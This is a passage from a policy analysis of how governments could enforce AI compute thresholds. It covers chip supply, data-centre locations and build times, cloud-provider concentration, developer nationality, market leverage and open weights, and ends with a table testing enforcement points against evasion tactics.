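A country with a few percent of the world's new chips can still train a large model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. At 50% utilisation, it could do 10^26 FLOP, the California and New York threshold, in about a month. At the 11% that Reflection seems to have achieved with Beam, it would take a little over four months. The supply chain therefore limits how many such runs China can do at once, and how well it can serve customers during them, more than it limits any single run.

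Horinger also depends partly on foreign parts. It uses Huawei's 910B and 910C chips, and engineers who took a 910C apart found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei may find it harder to build another such site if, as Epoch AI assumes, it uses up its stock of foreign parts by the end of 2026.

Chips that someone already owns are beyond the reach of a condition on new sales. Their weight in the total falls quickly, though, because the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You. If that growth continues, the chips sold before a given date will make up the following share of all the computing power ever sold:

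- after one year: 1 ÷ 2.5 = 40%
- after two years: 1 ÷ 2.5² = 16%
- after four years: 1 ÷ 2.5⁴ = about 3%

A location check on new chips would thus cover about 60% of the world's AI computing power one year after it started and 84% after two. It could take much longer to constrain one determined developer. Epoch AI found that leading chips stayed in use for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after their release. A company that stockpiled the newest chips just before a ban could expect to keep up for several years, as DeepSeek seems to have done.

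### Where the large sites are

Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%. 何 reports that the American share of new computing power was 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, but many of its chips are slow.

Other counts are similar for the United States but higher for China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers a list of known machines, puts the United States at about 75% of total performance and China at 15%. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the American security think tank CNAS, gives the same combined share of 90%. The 10% and 15% figures for China may differ because customs records and lists of supercomputers miss different things.

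A rule covering only training done within a country's borders would therefore apply to very little in most countries. In *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put the European Union's share of high-performance AI computing in 2025 at less than 5%. They found no major publicly known AI clusters operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

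The five largest sites that companies plan to finish by 2028 are all American. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to reach about 2,263 megawatts and the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle to grow from 1,037 to 1,925 megawatts. The Horinger site in China has 170 megawatts and may reach 351 by early 2028. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counts three Chinese sites among the world's 60 largest.

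The United States' lead doesn't stop computing from growing elsewhere. For example, if other countries' share of new computing fell from 28% to 22% in a year while total sales grew 2.5-fold, those countries would still receive almost twice as much new computing as the year before (2.5 × 22 ÷ 28 ≈ 1.96).

### How long a site takes

It takes years to build a large site, and the time varies a good deal by country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the months between a project's approval and its first operation:

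| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

These are rough medians for large operators. They exclude the search for land and early permits, and a 100-megawatt site needs about another year to reach full capacity. The American figure is for a state as welcoming as Texas. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a similar range of construction times for the sites Epoch AI follows, from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

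Connecting to the electricity grid causes most of the delay. In the United States, new power plants of more than 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months in 2024 for approval of their connection requests, and another 35 months to begin commercial operation. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes up to five. In Britain, a grid connection takes about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere. Some developers have reportedly turned from Germany to Belgium because of the queue for grid connections.

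Phillips-Robins and colleagues also built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre, worth about $10 billion over its life. It compares what different setbacks would cost an American site:

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| Opening six months late | $353 million |
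| No state tax incentives | $338 million |

The model uses public data and assumes that chips will keep earning high prices, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts. It gives an idea of how lax a country's law would have to be to attract a site. A country that took 18 months longer than Texas to connect a site would have to offer another advantage worth roughly $877 million. A lighter reporting duty might save a large developer a few million dollars a year, which is far less.

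Legal delay has the same effect. If Malaysian operators wait six months for an American chip licence while American companies with sites in Malaysia don't, the wait could cost them several hundred million dollars for each 100 megawatts of capacity. That would be a strong reason to build in another country or let an American company build instead.

Once a site is running, its building stays in place, but its IT equipment, which makes up 70% to 80% of the cost of a new AI data centre, could be moved. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out a building and installing and connecting the racks takes about 150 days from the completion of the roof to the start of operation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a full 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month, so an owner that took five months to move its chips into an empty hall abroad would lose about $1 billion in revenue. The owner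 would also need a hall with power, and those are scarce. Owners are therefore unlikely to ship installed chips abroad to avoid anything short of a ban, though they can easily send new chips somewhere else.

### What can be seen from outside

Satellite images aren't much use to Epoch AI's researchers until they know roughly where to look, so they first find candidate sites through company announcements, news, third-party databases and social media. Low-resolution images are available about every three days, unless clouds block the view, and sharper ones only occasionally. The researchers often estimate a site's power from its visible cooling equipment, but the actual cooling capacity can be twice or half what their model gives.

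By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing. More than half was therefore still outside the dataset, although governments could also use power companies' records and their own inspection powers to find it.

The size of a site also says less about a training run than one might expect. OpenAI's site at Abilene had about 100,000 chips and drew more than 200 megawatts in late 2025, or about two kilowatts per chip. At that rate, and with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second per chip, a developer that wanted to finish a run in 100 days would need this much power:

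| Run | At 50% utilisation | At 11% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 2 MW | 8 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP (California and New York) | 19 MW | 84 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest known in mid-2026) | 93 MW | 420 MW |

In the United States, Epoch AI generally tracks only sites planned to reach about 100 megawatts or more, and it misses some of those. Only the largest run in the table might need a site that big, so a developer could exceed either legal threshold at an American site too small for Epoch AI to track. This gets easier as chips become more efficient. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computing per watt as the A100, from 2020.

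### The cloud companies

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone has about a quarter of the world total. All five companies have their headquarters in the United States, so the US has authority under the nationality principle over most of the world's AI computing, wherever it is located.

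It is harder to say how much of that computing is abroad, because Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, not where they are. The best published figure is still Richardson and colleagues' estimate that roughly 48% of investment in data-centre projects is outside the United States.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.03 million H100-equivalents of computing abroad. That would be a little over 2% of the world's deployed AI computing, which totals about 44 million H100-equivalents if, as Liang reports, the 60 or so largest sites accounted for about 12 million, or 27%. Beijing has authority over the companies that rent these machines, but the owners answer to other governments.

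*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes placing duties on the legal entity that owns and runs a data centre, not on the building. If Amazon had to report large training runs, a customer could not avoid the report by moving a job from Amazon's data centres in Virginia to those in Frankfurt. The proposal also covers companies that supply their own computing. Otherwise, Google and Meta could avoid the duties by training on their own machines, because there would be no customer.

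They also warned that AI work would migrate to countries with looser rules unless many governments adopted the scheme. Concentrated ownership makes that less of a problem for the United States than they feared. A customer that wanted to avoid all five companies at the end of 2025 had to find capacity in the remaining 29%, which included the chips of Chinese companies and other American ones. A small developer could have done this easily, but a frontier developer would have had few options.

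A home state's authority also has limits. The US government can order Microsoft to hand over records from its site in Ireland, but Irish and EU law also apply there and may forbid the disclosure. Liu and Turobov point out that neither a company's headquarters nor its production in a country by itself gives the government control over what the company supplies. Companies based in Switzerland take part in nine elements of the supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. In Vietnam, local firms supply one element, while four are located on its territory.

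American authority is of little use to other governments unless Washington shares what it learns, and many of them are trying to depend on Washington less. CNAS keeps an index of "sovereign AI" projects, in which governments put public money into domestic computing, models or data. These projects could put more computing under local owners, but so far the five American companies' share of computing has been rising.

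### The developers

There are also few frontier developers. CNAS reports that companies in the United States and China have built virtually all of the top-ranked foundation models. The two governments can therefore regulate almost every frontier training run through the company that ordered it, even if the job runs abroad or at several sites.

A company can change its headquarters with a few documents, which weakens any rule that depends on a company's nationality. American tax law has long addressed this problem. If an American company moves to a foreign parent but its old shareholders keep at least 80% of the new group, the tax authorities generally still treat it as American unless the group has substantial business in the new country. A compute rule could be based on a similar ownership test, or on where most of the staff work.

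Staff, investors and lenders are slower to move than a parent company. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Singapore would have to persuade its researchers to move and get them visas, or leave them in an American subsidiary that American law still covers. Governments can also regulate developers through their investors. A company that lists its shares in New York has to make disclosures to American regulators even if its headquarters are elsewhere. Outside money is likely to matter more, because Epoch AI expected the capital spending of the five large American companies to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Chinese developers have less revenue to fall back on, as China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

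Governments will have to watch more developers as training becomes cheaper. The amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI. If that trend continues, the run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP considered earlier, which would cost about $216 million in rented chips today, would cost about $108 million in mid-2029 and $54 million at the end of 2031. Better algorithms would further lower the cost of matching a given model. The highest tier of developers may stay small because the largest runs keep growing, but universities, banks and smaller states could eventually train models as capable as those that thresholds target today.

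Rules aimed at frontier developers also don't cover most chips. Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories don't use most of the world's AI computing, though their share could grow much larger within a few years.

### The customers

Because customers stay where they are, a government with a large market has authority even over companies that have only customers there. The EU is the clearest example. It hosts less than 5% of high-performance AI computing but applies the AI Act to almost every leading developer.

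Revenue also affects the value of computing more than location does. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 5% rise in steady revenue increases a data centre's value by about 8.5%, while building in the Emirates instead of the United States increases it by about 3.5%, before counting the risk of war. If a fall in revenue had a similar effect, a developer that lost 5% of its revenue by leaving a market would lose more than it could gain from the best site in the world.

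A developer with €20 billion in revenue that earns a fifth of it in the EU would lose €4 billion a year in sales by leaving. The AI Act's largest fine for developers of general-purpose models would be €600 million in this case, so if the developer expected one such fine a year, it might prefer to break the rules and pay. The Commission's power to order a model off the market is therefore a stronger threat to it than the fine.

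Governments with small markets have much less leverage over developers. A developer that earns 0.2% of its revenue in a country may leave if complying with its rules is expensive. Small countries can get around this by acting together, as EU members do, or by copying a larger market's rules so that compliance costs the developer almost nothing extra. Governments also can't use market access to regulate a model that a company trains and uses only for itself, unless the law covers internal use.

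### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run it without buying anything from the developer. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that use of open models that need relatively little computing is growing, and that Chinese chips now run popular models.

The shortage of advanced chips limits this use much less than it limits training. Huawei's 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has about a terabyte, enough for Beam's weights and many conversations at once. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 430,000 of these chips in 2026. They could run more than 50,000 copies of Beam, even though Huawei's total output that year comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power.

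A government can still regulate companies that build an open model into their products or serve it to large numbers of people, but it can't do much about someone who runs a copy in private. If the danger comes from private use, the government has to act before the model is released, through the developer or the company that rents chips to the developer.

The table below tests the enforcement points against the four moves, for a developer that keeps its model's weights private.

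| Who enforces, and where | Sending the job | Splitting the job | Shipping the chips | Re-homing the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments that control chip production, at the sale of new chips | In part: only if the terms cover renters | Holds: every site still needs chips | In part: smugglers can resell them | In part: a new nationality may qualify |
| Host state, at a large site | Fails: the job leaves its territory | In part: it sees only the local share | In part: moving is slow and costly, but possible | Holds: the building stays |
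| Home state of the cloud company, through the provider | In part: the customer can switch to a foreign provider | In part: each provider sees its own share | Holds: unless the provider sells them | In part: the real owners may be hard to trace |
| Home state of the developer, through the company | Holds: the same company trains the model | Holds: the company answers for the total | Holds: the rule doesn't depend on hardware | Fails: unless the law looks at owners or staff |
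| Government of a large market, at the point of sale | Holds: the customers stay | Holds: the law counts the whole model | Holds: the customers stay | Holds: the customers stay |
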